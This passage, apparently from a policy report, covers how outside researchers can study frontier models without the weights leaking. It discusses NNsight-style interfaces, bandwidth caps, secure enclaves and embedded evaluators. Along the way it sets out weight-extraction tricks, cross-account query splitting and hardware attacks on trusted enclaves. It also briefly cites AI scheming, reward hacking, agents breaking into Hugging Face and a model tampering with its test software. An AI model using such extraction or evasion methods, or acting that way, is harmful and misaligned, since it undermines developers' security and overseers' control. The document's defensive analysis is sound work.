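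Comments on the blog post *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* take the case for restriction further. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning open models. Users run the training algorithm on their own computers and call a few basic functions on the server, so none of their code runs alongside the weights. One commenter reports that NNsight's engineers saw little risk of malicious code because the operations they allow are so simple, but adds that accepting any submitted code still gives an attacker far more to exploit than accepting none. Another thinks that reading and adding vectors between layers, even at a single layer, would make most interpretability work on frontier models possible. If that is right, a host could offer a handful of fixed functions and still support most studies, though not the circuit tracing or free choice of layers described earlier.

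Restricting operations prevents a program from opening a network connection, but it does not limit what the permitted operations return. NNsight's operations cover weight updates and training as well as activations. NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters to work with, which protects the shared model from alteration but does not keep the weights secret. That hardly matters for Llama, but it would be a serious problem for a closed model, whose developer would have to remove the weights from everything an experiment can save.

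The interface would also have to block a less obvious route to the weights. The description of version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight* library shows how to apply a layer out of its normal order, which is the usual way to compute the logit lens. If users can choose the vector the layer is applied to, they can recover its weights as with the toy layer, most simply by feeding in 10,000 vectors that each have a single non-zero entry. A safer interface would offer the logit lens as a ready-made function that accepts only the model's own activations and returns the few most likely tokens.

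Version 0.6.2 also differs from the 2024 design. It captures the researcher's source code and runs it directly in a separate thread, which waits for the model to produce each value the code needs. This lets researchers write more natural programs. But the safety argument based on a fixed list of operations does not automatically apply, so a host would have to confine the running program, for example by blocking access to files and the network and limiting its running time. For a closed frontier model, the graph is the better starting point. Studies that need arbitrary code fit better in an enclave, where the host can review the output.

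### Why raw activations have to stay on the server

The volume of activations settles much of the remaining design. At 20 kilobytes per token, a billion tokens of text yield 20 terabytes from a single layer of the trillion-parameter model, twenty times the size of the weights. The discussion about Tinker gives a sense of what studies use: 20 gigabytes for a probe trained on a million vectors of this width, while dictionaries commonly need more than 500 million vectors. These are the times over an outgoing connection limited to 1 megabit per second:

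| What leaves the server | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for the probe study (6,000 vectors) | 120 MB | 16 minutes |
| Activations for a probe trained on a million vectors | 20 GB | 2 days |
| Weights, compressed to 1.15 bits each | 144 GB | 13 days |
| Weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 93 days |
| Activations for a dictionary (500 million vectors) | 10 TB | 2.5 years |
| Activations for a billion tokens | 20 TB | 5 years |

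A limit on exported bytes applies equally to activations and weights, so any limit that makes it impractical to export the weights also makes it impractical to export the activations needed to train a dictionary. If a host raised the limit for one dictionary project, it would leave room to export dozens of compressed copies of the model.

The dictionary therefore has to be trained where the model runs. The researcher sends in the text, which takes up only a few gigabytes for a billion tokens, and the training settings. The server computes a batch of activations, uses it to adjust the dictionary and then discards it, so it never has to store the full 20 terabytes of activations. A finished dictionary with 100,000 features consists of two matrices of 10,000 by 100,000 numbers and takes up 4 gigabytes. With a million features it takes up 40 gigabytes, more than a quarter of the size of a compressed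 copy of the model. A large dictionary should therefore stay on the server too, where the researcher can look up features and use them for steering.

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) makes the general argument for such limits. Bau, who leads NDIF, wanted providers to keep outgoing bandwidth so low that stealing a very large model would take all users' combined allowance for many months or years. Legitimate users would hardly notice, because NNsight lets them work on the server and download very little. Given the compression results in the previous section, the cap must be lower than it seemed in 2024. For a theft of 144 gigabytes to take a year, all users together could download only about 395 megabytes a day, enough for three probe studies if each exports its raw vectors.

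### Summaries, rounding and noise

The same probe study transfers far less data if the server does the arithmetic. The server computes the averages that define the probe at each of the three layers and returns three directions of 20 kilobytes each. It then scores every vector and returns 6,000 two-byte scores. The total is 72 kilobytes instead of 120 megabytes, so the daily allowance of 395 megabytes would cover more than five thousand such studies.

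Raw vectors give researchers more flexibility than summaries. A researcher who has them can notice an outlier, try another kind of probe or answer a referee's question without going back to the host. With only summaries, each analysis that wasn't planned in advance requires another request. Users of eDIF ran into this problem and asked for compressed outputs and for ways to chain steps on the server, such as selecting the strongest activations and then fitting a probe to them. A sensible compromise is to return summaries for the whole study and raw vectors for a small sample of prompts.

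A host that returns summaries such as averages also has to set a minimum group size, because the average over one prompt is that prompt's raw activation. Even then, a researcher can sometimes recover a raw activation from two permitted averages. For example, if an activation averages 1.0 over three prompts and 1.25 over the same three plus a fourth, its value on the fourth prompt is 4 × 1.25 − 3 × 1.0 = 2.

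Rounding reduces both the amount of data that leaves and its value. At 8 bits per number, a vector takes up 10 kilobytes instead of 20. Many probes would work almost as well on the rounded data. In the toy example, rounding the new prompt's score from 1.6 to 1.5 leaves it much closer to the test questions' 2 than to the ordinary requests' 0. Rounding would do more harm to studies of small effects. Rounding to 16 bits slowed but did not stop the extraction attack on isolated blocks described in the previous section, so rounding cannot replace a limit on the number of requests.

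Random noise has a similar effect, but an attacker can remove it by repeating a request and averaging the answers. Averaging 100 answers cuts the noise tenfold. The host can prevent this by returning the same noise for identical requests. Tlaie and Farrell include differential privacy among the safeguards for outside evaluations. It adds enough noise to a result to hide whether any one record was in the data. That guarantee covers single records and may not extend to a weight matrix that influences every answer.

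Noise also makes honest researchers' measurements less precise, so they need more prompts to compensate. Volume limits hinder them little as long as the analysis runs on the server. The host should therefore start with volume limits and server-side summaries, round what it returns to the precision the study needs, and add noise only where it still sees a specific attack.

### How these interfaces fail and how it shows

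Code that escapes its confinement may try to open network connections, read files or keep running after its request has ended. Ordinary experiments do none of these things, and each leaves a trace on the machine, so the host can treat a single case as an alarm. Interference between users is harder to see. In the eDIF pilot, access to shared parameters occasionally crashed models that were spread over several graphics cards. The crashes were accidental, but they show that shared machinery can disrupt users' work. A host can run a fixed prompt between jobs and compare the result with a stored answer; if the result changes, something has altered the model. Where several users' prompts run in the same batch, the interface must also confine each user's code to the activations from that user's own prompts. If a result depends on who else is using the model at the time, activations may be leaking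 between users.

**Queries combined across accounts.** The subtraction above works just as well if two accounts make one request each, and each request looks harmless on its own. Fifty accounts could likewise divide the 10,000 vectors that reveal a matrix into batches of 200. The host can detect this only by comparing accounts and looking for near-identical sets of prompts, vectors with a single non-zero entry, or requests that fit together without overlapping. Limits therefore have to apply to people and institutions as well as to accounts. If anyone with an email address can get a key, one person can easily open many accounts. NDIF makes this harder by requiring users of its NSF-funded machines to create accounts through CILogin, a sign-in service for research institutions.

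**Unannounced model changes.** If the host replaces a model with a slightly retrained version, the answers may look the same even though the activations have shifted, and scores from a probe fitted to the old version then drift for no visible reason. Compressing the weights or splitting them differently across machines might have a similar effect, and Heithoff and colleagues plan to study how both affect interpretability results. A researcher can detect these changes by recording the activations for a few dozen prompts on the first day and repeating the measurement regularly. The host can help by attaching to every result an identifier computed from the weight file and run settings. Bau's memo lists automatic model updates among the safety benefits of a shared service because they let a provider respond quickly to a new danger, but they also make studies harder to replicate. Keeping the old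 version available to approved studies while moving everyone else to the new one would largely preserve both the safety benefit and the ability to replicate results.

**Researchers revealing unpublished ideas.** The host needs logs to spot the patterns above, but a log of submitted experiments shows which hypothesis a researcher is testing, and the host may be a competitor. Bau observed that application developers are understandably reluctant to give their fine-tuning data and innovations to model developers who might compete with them. Safety researchers who are about to criticise a company's model have a similar reason for caution. They would find out late, if at all, that the host had used their ideas. If the company published a similar result first, or quietly fixed a flaw before the researcher could report it, that would not prove that anybody had read the log.

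Bau proposes a neutral host, initially the NSF service, with no stake in either side's business. This adds no exposure for open models, but the developer of a closed model has to hand its weights to the host. That puts at least two more copies at another site, where its administrators could reach them. Alternatively, the developer can keep the model and split the request log into two parts. Security staff see the account, the layers, the number of tokens and the bytes returned for every request, which is enough to enforce limits. The submitted code stays sealed unless an alarm goes off, and each unsealing is recorded where the researcher can see it. The researcher still has to trust the company to follow these rules, unless the hardware hides the code from the operator.

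## Secure enclaves and supervised rooms

Chips with trusted execution environments are already on sale. They encrypt data while working on it, so an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets nothing readable. A developer and an outside researcher can use such chips to build a research enclave, a closed environment where the researcher can work on the model but cannot take it out. This kind of enclave depends on people checking code before it runs. A research enclave can also be a supervised room with company machines and no outside connection, which depends on staff watching visitors and checking what they carry out.

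### One study inside a technical enclave

The four researchers from the earlier sections could run their probe study on the trillion-parameter model without showing the developer their 2,000 prompts by using the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). The procedure relies on PySyft, an OpenMined program that takes in each side's code and data and runs nothing until both sides approve.

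The developer brings the weights and the code that runs the model, and the researchers bring their prompts and analysis code. If the two pieces of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its own asset for the other to test against. One side then starts the enclave and pays for it, which gives that side only one special power, the ability to switch the machine off.

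Next, both sides check which software the machine is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the hash completely. The processor then produces a report of the hashes, called an attestation, and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers burned into the chip at the factory. The chip's maker publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.

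The researcher checks that the report's signature comes from a genuine chip. The report must also contain a random number that the researcher has just sent, which rules out an old report, and its hashes must match the expected ones. To get the expected hashes, the researcher rebuilds the software from its public source code and hashes the result, or relies on someone trustworthy who has done so. The graphics chips need a separate check. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a protocol in which the user requires attestation from both the processor and the graphics chip before sending any data.

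The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. Only the enclave can read data encrypted with that key, so neither side can be tricked into sending its secrets to a different machine that forwards a valid report.

The developer can now give the enclave access to the weights. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the weights arrive as an encrypted file, and the developer releases the decryption key only after the attestation succeeds. The operator can store the whole terabyte file but cannot read the weights, because they are decrypted only in protected memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues instead have the developer stream the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

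Each side then reviews and approves the other's code, and the enclave runs the study. As agreed beforehand, the researchers receive the 72 kilobytes of probe directions and scores from the previous section, and the developer receives nothing. The enclave then deletes its data and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory. The developer should also make its key for decrypting the weights valid for only one run, because anyone who obtained that key later could decrypt a weight file left on a disk.

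The study adds at most two items to the host's count, an encrypted file and a copy loaded in protected memory during the run. It adds no account that can read the weights, but it does add software that runs beside them.

### What both sides still have to trust

An operator who wanted to read the enclave's memory would normally need the chip maker's help. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore say the guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. Outsiders also have to trust Intel or AMD for the processor's firmware, which they cannot inspect. Every customer gets the same firmware, so it is a poor tool for attacking just one of them. If a chip's secret numbers leaked, or its maker mishandled the certification keys, nobody could rely on the reports.

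Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If both sides approve a program that copies the prompts to an outside server, the enclave will run it. Someone has to read the code, and each side may want to hide part of its own. Trask, Messing and colleagues let a party hide sections of its code as long as the enclave confirms that those sections call only functions on an approved list, none of which can reach a network. They reason that even a secret model design consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two arrays.

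That solution protects the researchers better than the developer. Hidden model code cannot send the prompts anywhere once network functions are off the list, but hidden analysis code could leak weights through the results it returns to the researchers. A script that uses only array operations could copy weights into what looks like a list of scores, so the visible part of the program has to cap the size of the results. The 72 kilobytes that the probe study returns could hold about half a millionth of a compressed copy of the model.

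The researchers also need to know that they are testing the model the public uses. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that developers have an incentive to swap versions between a test and commercial release. An enclave can attest to the weight-file identifier that the previous section suggested attaching to every result, but this doesn't show that customers get the same model unless the commercial service publishes a matching attestation.

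### From GPT-2 to a commercial model

OpenMined first tried the idea in 2024 with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the secrets. It ran on Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and NVIDIA's H100, the first graphics chip to support confidential computing. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the human steps took the rest. The researcher could see the model's full architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the main goal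 of protecting both sides' real secrets.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses trusted hardware to run safety benchmarks, so that both users and auditors can verify that a model complies. It notes that the method still depends on the hardware's makers.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that put real secrets into an enclave. AVERI, the auditing institute, supplied the prompts, and its staff judged the answers. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model ran on one 80-gigabyte H100 in Google's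 cloud.

Isaac and colleagues say that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts, but the technical report supports a weaker claim. The engineers could not rebuild Google's model code from open-source parts in time, so some of it went in without inspection or an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Nobody outside Google can fully reproduce the operating system builds, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google also developed the model, owned the machines, and used its own services to sign and verify the attestation. AVERI's prompts were well protected from leaking accidentally into Gemini's training data, but less protected from Google deliberately trying to read them.

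Flash Lite is far smaller than the trillion-parameter model, which would need 13 such H100s just to hold its weights at one byte each. A test that McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe came closer to that size. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used it to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 graphics chips. It also attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. These are the post's timings for a test job, with the corresponding increases for GLM-5.1:

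| Setup | Protection off | Protection on | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Step-by-step mode, no activation tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | |
| Step-by-step mode with the activation tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The protected graphics chip computes at nearly full speed, but encrypting its traffic with the processor causes delay. Ordinary serving limits that traffic by recording the instructions for a token once and replaying them. A replay skips the code that copies out activations, so the tool makes the processor send every instruction separately, and encryption delays each one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers under study this way.

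The table also shows that encryption causes the smaller part of the delay. Without encryption, step-by-step mode with the activation tool takes about 3.5 times as long as ordinary serving, and with encryption it takes about 4.9 times as long. For an interpretability team that already accepts the slow mode on an open machine, moving to the enclave would make runs take about 40% longer.

Other figures for plain text generation are lower, but they come mostly from the seller of the chips. Both OpenMined reports use NVIDIA's figure of under 5%, and NVIDIA has since described the overhead on its newer Blackwell chips as minimal in tests with the Qwen 3.5 model. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for confidential serving, offers a way to check such claims. Its tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model measure the system's own overhead separately from the hardware's. Some developers run models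 on accelerators without built-in protection. For these, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* includes a second design, in which a protected processor acts as a bridge to the accelerator.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that when a model needs several machines, the timing of messages between graphics chips could reveal proprietary details even if the messages are encrypted. They call for research on this before anyone scales up.

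### Hiding the test from the developer

Most schemes for outside access protect only the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need protection too. They say a privacy problem exists when one side needs something the other wants to keep private, and a mutual privacy problem exists when this is true of both sides.

The probe study has a mutual privacy problem. The developer wants to protect the model's internals, but the researchers need activations from three layers. The researchers want to hide their prompts, but the developer needs assurance that they are staying within the agreed limits. Reading the prompts is the easiest way to get that assurance, though the developer has no other use for them.

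Researchers have good reasons to hide their tests from developers. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training data of roughly half of 31 models. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions, because running the fully private set through a company's interface would have exposed it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

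Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to secret tests. The first is that secret tests are hard for anyone else to criticise, and they reply that an accreditation body could vet the evaluators. The second is that developers can help if they know what an evaluator is trying to do, as Anthropic said after an early audit by the group now called METR. They answer that evaluators could instead get more information about the model and accept that they will sometimes rediscover what the developer knows. That reply is more convincing for question-and-answer tests than for interpretability. A developer's staff know which layers are worth reading and how strongly one can steer the model before its outputs become incoherent, and a team that has to hide its purpose cannot easily ask them.

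Hiding the prompts also removes the developer's main defence against misuse. An earlier section recommended that someone read the logs of a capable helpful-only variant every day, but nobody at the company can read them in a double-blind test. In the Gemini pilot, only AVERI saw the answers to prompts about weapons. That matters little for a small model Google already sells, but would matter a great deal for an unreleased model without safeguards. The two sides could run a misuse classifier inside the enclave and let the developer see only the number of alarms. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything, though they expect developers to resist giving up that much control.

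Zero-knowledge proofs protect the weights without special hardware. A developer first publishes a commitment, a number that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The developer later runs an agreed test and produces a mathematical proof, which anyone can check, that the committed weights gave the stated result. No one has to trust the chip maker, and the machine can be anywhere.

The proof has to cover every step of the arithmetic, so producing it takes a lot of computation. If the trillion-parameter model uses each weight once per token, a 1,000-token answer takes about a quadrillion multiplications. An enclave adds a few per cent of overhead to these multiplications, while a proof requires additional work for every one. Charnock and colleagues expect that privacy tools of this kind will have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at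 scale.

A proof also shows less than an enclave can, because it confirms only one result of one fixed computation and does not let a researcher explore the model's internals. It does not hide the test from the developer either. Bucknall and colleagues examined two proposals from 2024, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues and by South and colleagues, and found that both assume the developer sees the whole audit. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better suited to verifying a developer's score on a public test than to outside research. They can also work alongside enclaves, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists both among the techniques that OpenMined's software combines.

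### Work that nobody can approve in advance

A benchmark runs once, and both sides can read its code beforehand, but interpretability researchers usually choose each experiment after seeing the last result, so each one would need its own approval. In the 2024 pilot, people needed almost 27 minutes to agree on one tiny job. At that rate, a researcher who ran 40 experiments a day would need about 18 hours of approvals. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

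The two sides can save most of that time by approving a set of tools once, instead of approving every experiment. In the design that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe, auditors can work freely inside the enclave with tools that capture activations, steer the model, compute gradients for its inputs and show which specialised parts of it handle a token, with limits on the data that leave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had similarly suggested adding NNsight, the library behind NDIF, so that an outsider could propose an experiment without learning the whole architecture.

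This amounts to the research interface of the previous section with the prompts hidden from the host, which makes some attacks harder to catch. The host cannot read requests, so it cannot spot near-identical sets of prompts. The approved software has to look for them itself, including across earlier sessions, so it needs a protected record that remains after the enclave shuts down.

Some work needs more freedom than any approved toolset allows, such as reading weight matrices to see what they contain or developing a new method day by day. A supervised room suits this work better. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including on-site document rooms, escorts, personnel screening and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. Brundage and colleagues propose showing certain information on site to only part of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality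 agreement. They compare this with what companies already share with financial auditors and potential buyers.

Visitors would hand over their code and data on arrival, and staff would scan the files and copy them to a machine with no network connection. The visitors could then run any code without prior review, including scripts that print weights. At the end of the day they would leave their results in a folder, and staff would decide what could go out. Giving visitors accounts like those of employees would let them into far more of the company, so a room should work without such accounts.

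A supervised room adds the same two copies of the weights as any separate machine on the host's premises. Locked ports and a ban on personal devices guard against a visitor copying the weights to a drive. A phone camera is a minor threat to the weights, since photographing one matrix of 100 million numbers at 5,000 per screen would take 20,000 pictures. But it is a serious threat to short material, such as the model's architecture or attack instructions written by a helpful-only variant.

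Supervised rooms give researchers no privacy from the developer, which owns the machines and can record every keystroke. A team could keep its final test private by exploring in the room with prompts it is willing to reveal, then running the test in a technical enclave with prompts the developer has never seen. Rooms also require travel and staff time.

### Where the machine stands

In 2025, security researchers disclosed two practical attacks on trusted execution environments, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require the attacker to open the machine and insert a small device, called an interposer, between the memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the deterministic memory encryption in current processors, which produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address until the key changes.

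If one address holds a secret that switches between 0 and 1, an attacker watching the memory traffic might see the encrypted values A, B, B, A. Even without the key, the attacker learns when the secret changes, and correctly guessing what A stands for decodes the whole sequence. TEE.fail extracts secrets from patterns of this kind. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same place in memory and exploits the overlap.

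Chip makers could fix this only by changing the encryption circuits in the processor. Intel's older consumer version, Client-SGX, resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. An attacker who extracted the key that signs attestation reports could also forge reports that make an unprotected machine look genuine.

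An enclave is therefore only as safe as the building it is in. If the machine is at a university, the weights are exposed to anyone there who can open it. If it is in the developer's data centre, as in the Gemini pilot, the weights are as safe as before, but the researchers' prompts are exposed to the developer. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that either party could host the enclave, because nobody needed to trust the host. The physical attacks have made that advice unsafe for whichever side does not control the building. A cloud company with no stake in the study is a better host if both sides accept its physical security.

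An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and its software but not the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to provide assurance that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse trusted hardware. Either method would require trusting an additional party.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) notes that trusted hardware remains vulnerable to attackers who measure its timing or power use, or who exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. *Proof of Cloud* refers to published attacks on Intel's and AMD's current designs. The attestation report includes the firmware's version, so developers can respond to some of these attacks by refusing to release weights to a machine with outdated firmware.

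Isolation can also fail through an ordinary mistake. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of an enclave left open to remote logins. Its attestation is correct, but an administrator can log in afterwards and change the code. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a third-party test environment thought to be closed had internet access. Hurel and colleagues include misconfigured infrastructure in their risk matrix and describe access to infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

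A host can test for such mistakes before any weights arrive by running a program inside the enclave, or on the machine in the room, that tries to reach outside addresses and neighbouring machines. Every attempt should fail. The host should repeat the test after each change to the network or the software, because the hashes in an attestation report describe the software as it was when it loaded. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt immediately if a model under test tampered with its own test software. Because the hashes are taken at loading, this would happen only if the enclave were also engineered to keep measuring the software during the run.

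## Outside researchers working inside the company

With embedded access, an outside researcher gets a company account, usually a desk as well, and studies models where the company already runs them. Unlike a supervised room, this arrangement lets visitors into the company's own systems. It can give more people access without creating more copies of the weights. The risk then depends on what the new accounts can do, and the companies have published few details about that.

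Until recently, outside testers mostly received a model's final checkpoint shortly before release, although OpenAI has given some of them earlier checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because of a fault that arose much earlier in development than any final test. Some risks also depend on company procedures that a researcher with only an interface to the model cannot see, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model.

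### One contractor, then six evaluators

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models. He was trying to show that Claude 3 Opus could scheme, meaning hide its real aims from its developer. He had done almost all of the project at Redwood, and the new access let him redo some experiments more simply and add others.

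Greenblatt became a contractor because it was the most convenient way to arrange the access. He asked Anthropic to pay him as little as possible, received no equity and signed nothing that stopped him from criticising the company. His contract required him to keep Anthropic's information confidential until it became public, even after the work ended. He could copy that information only with authorisation or "in the ordinary course" of his work. Saving checkpoints is ordinary in machine learning, so that exception is vague when applied to model access. An access agreement should say which copies it allows. Whether Greenblatt could read the weight files has not been disclosed.

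METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, came next. It lists a March 2026 project in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

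Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

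Whether the six outsiders can read the weights is undisclosed here too, and the comparison with Anthropic's risk teams doesn't settle it. Matching permissions would let the outsiders open the weight files if those teams can, but would limit them to sending work to running models if that is all the teams can do. Reviewers of such an arrangement have to ask what access the comparison group has.

### OpenAI's four assessors

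Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get employee-like access there too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. They work under a common protocol that covers a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication.

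OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, lists model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources it may open to assessors. Each group gets only what its own assessment needs. These are the main public terms, with the two Anthropic arrangements for comparison:

| Researchers | People and time | Equipment and place | Models and internals | Publication |
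|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt at Anthropic | One contractor, one project | Not public | Employee-level model access | Confidentiality clause |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic's laptops, offices and tools | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; redactions in fixed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Inside OpenAI, with its tools and computing power | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, some training data | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
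| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Goodfire's own platform | Model internals | Findings as the work proceeds |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | OpenAI's on-site protocol | Outputs of checkpoints, training records | OpenAI's common protocol |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI's devices, workspace and infrastructure | A handful of models with raw reasoning, at least one of them internal-only | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

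It has not been disclosed whether any of the four groups at OpenAI may read the weights. OpenAI's wording for METR is "sampling relevant checkpoints", which in machine learning normally means running a model and collecting its answers, although "access to checkpoints" could mean access to the weight files themselves. Transluce's terms sound similar. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes reading transcripts, internal tests and raw reasoning, and using some of Transluce's own tools on the models, but does not mention activations or weights.

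Even researchers who can only run checkpoints may affect how many copies exist. Suppose the trillion-parameter model trains for 60 days, and the company saves a checkpoint every day but normally keeps only the last. Keeping all of them for an assessment would leave 59 extra terabytes of weights on disk. The company could instead run a fixed set of tests on each checkpoint and then delete it, but METR is supposed to revise its searches as it learns more, and it cannot go back to a deleted model. Keeping one checkpoint in ten, including the last, would add only five terabytes.

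### Where Goodfire's platform runs

Goodfire's project raises the most questions about exposure, because interpretability work needs a model's internals and because Goodfire brings its own software. OpenAI's announcement says Goodfire will use its platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes work of this type, in which researchers found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it) and built probes to detect the signal as it occurs.

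OpenAI and Goodfire have not made clear where the platform will run. Suppose Goodfire wants to follow one layer of the trillion-parameter model through those 60 checkpoints, using 2,000 prompts and one vector per prompt. That comes to 120,000 vectors, or 2.4 gigabytes. The location of the software determines what OpenAI would have to let out:

| Where the platform runs | New weight copies | What leaves OpenAI |
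|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's servers, on models already loaded | None | Reviewed results; two-byte scores for this study take up 240 kilobytes |
| Goodfire's servers, receiving activations | None | 2.4 GB for this study; about 10 TB to train a dictionary |
| Goodfire's servers, holding the weights | At least three per checkpoint | 1 TB per checkpoint |

The on-site environment and Goodfire's embedded staff suggest that the work was done on OpenAI's servers, which would be the sensible choice. Even the 2.4 gigabytes would take six days to transfer at the allowance of 395 megabytes a day calculated for a research interface.

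Running the platform on OpenAI's servers leaves some exposure. The software would run alongside the weights, so OpenAI needs to know whether Goodfire can update it remotely and whether it sends usage data or crash reports to Goodfire. Interpretability tools also often label a dictionary's features by sending the text that activates them to another language model. If that model belongs to an outside provider, labelling each feature would send pieces of OpenAI's training data to that provider. OpenAI could avoid this by labelling with one of its own models and blocking the platform's outside connections.

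Goodfire will also want to take improvements to its software out of OpenAI. A code change may be only a few kilobytes, but it may reveal the names or sizes of a model's layers, or a training method. OpenAI should therefore review outgoing code as carefully as outgoing data.

This matters more because of Goodfire's other relationships. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* calls it Anthropic-backed, so one of its investors competes with OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down the acquisition, and thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its assessments, which supports that view. A contractor can still find real faults, but the public should not treat its findings as an independent audit.

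### What to settle before anyone arrives

Embedded access requires a decision about whose laptops the researchers will use. Anthropic supplies METR's machines and OpenAI supplies Transluce's. Supplying the machines lets the company block external drives, log activity and wipe a lost device, but it could also let the company read the evaluators' notes and drafts. If the researchers bring their own machines, their notes are private, but the company depends on the evaluators' security. A reasonable division is to use company machines for everything that touches a model, and the evaluators' own machines for planning and for conclusions that contain no protected details.

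Permission to run a model should be separate from permission to read its weight files. Suppose 20 people at a company can read the files. Letting six embedded researchers read them too would raise the number of possible insider thieves by 30%, while letting the researchers only run models would not raise it. This protection fails if they can run any code they like on a machine with the weights loaded, because they may be able to copy the weights. Most studies of behaviour only require running the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes, but a host company can also rerun the test for a second team on a stored version of the model.

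Separation matters most for groups like METR, which now works inside two competing companies. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename for each unreleased model, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can query the model and read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. Staff practise answering awkward questions during training, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. The policy also warns against putting sensitive names in calendar events, because the screens outside meeting rooms display them.

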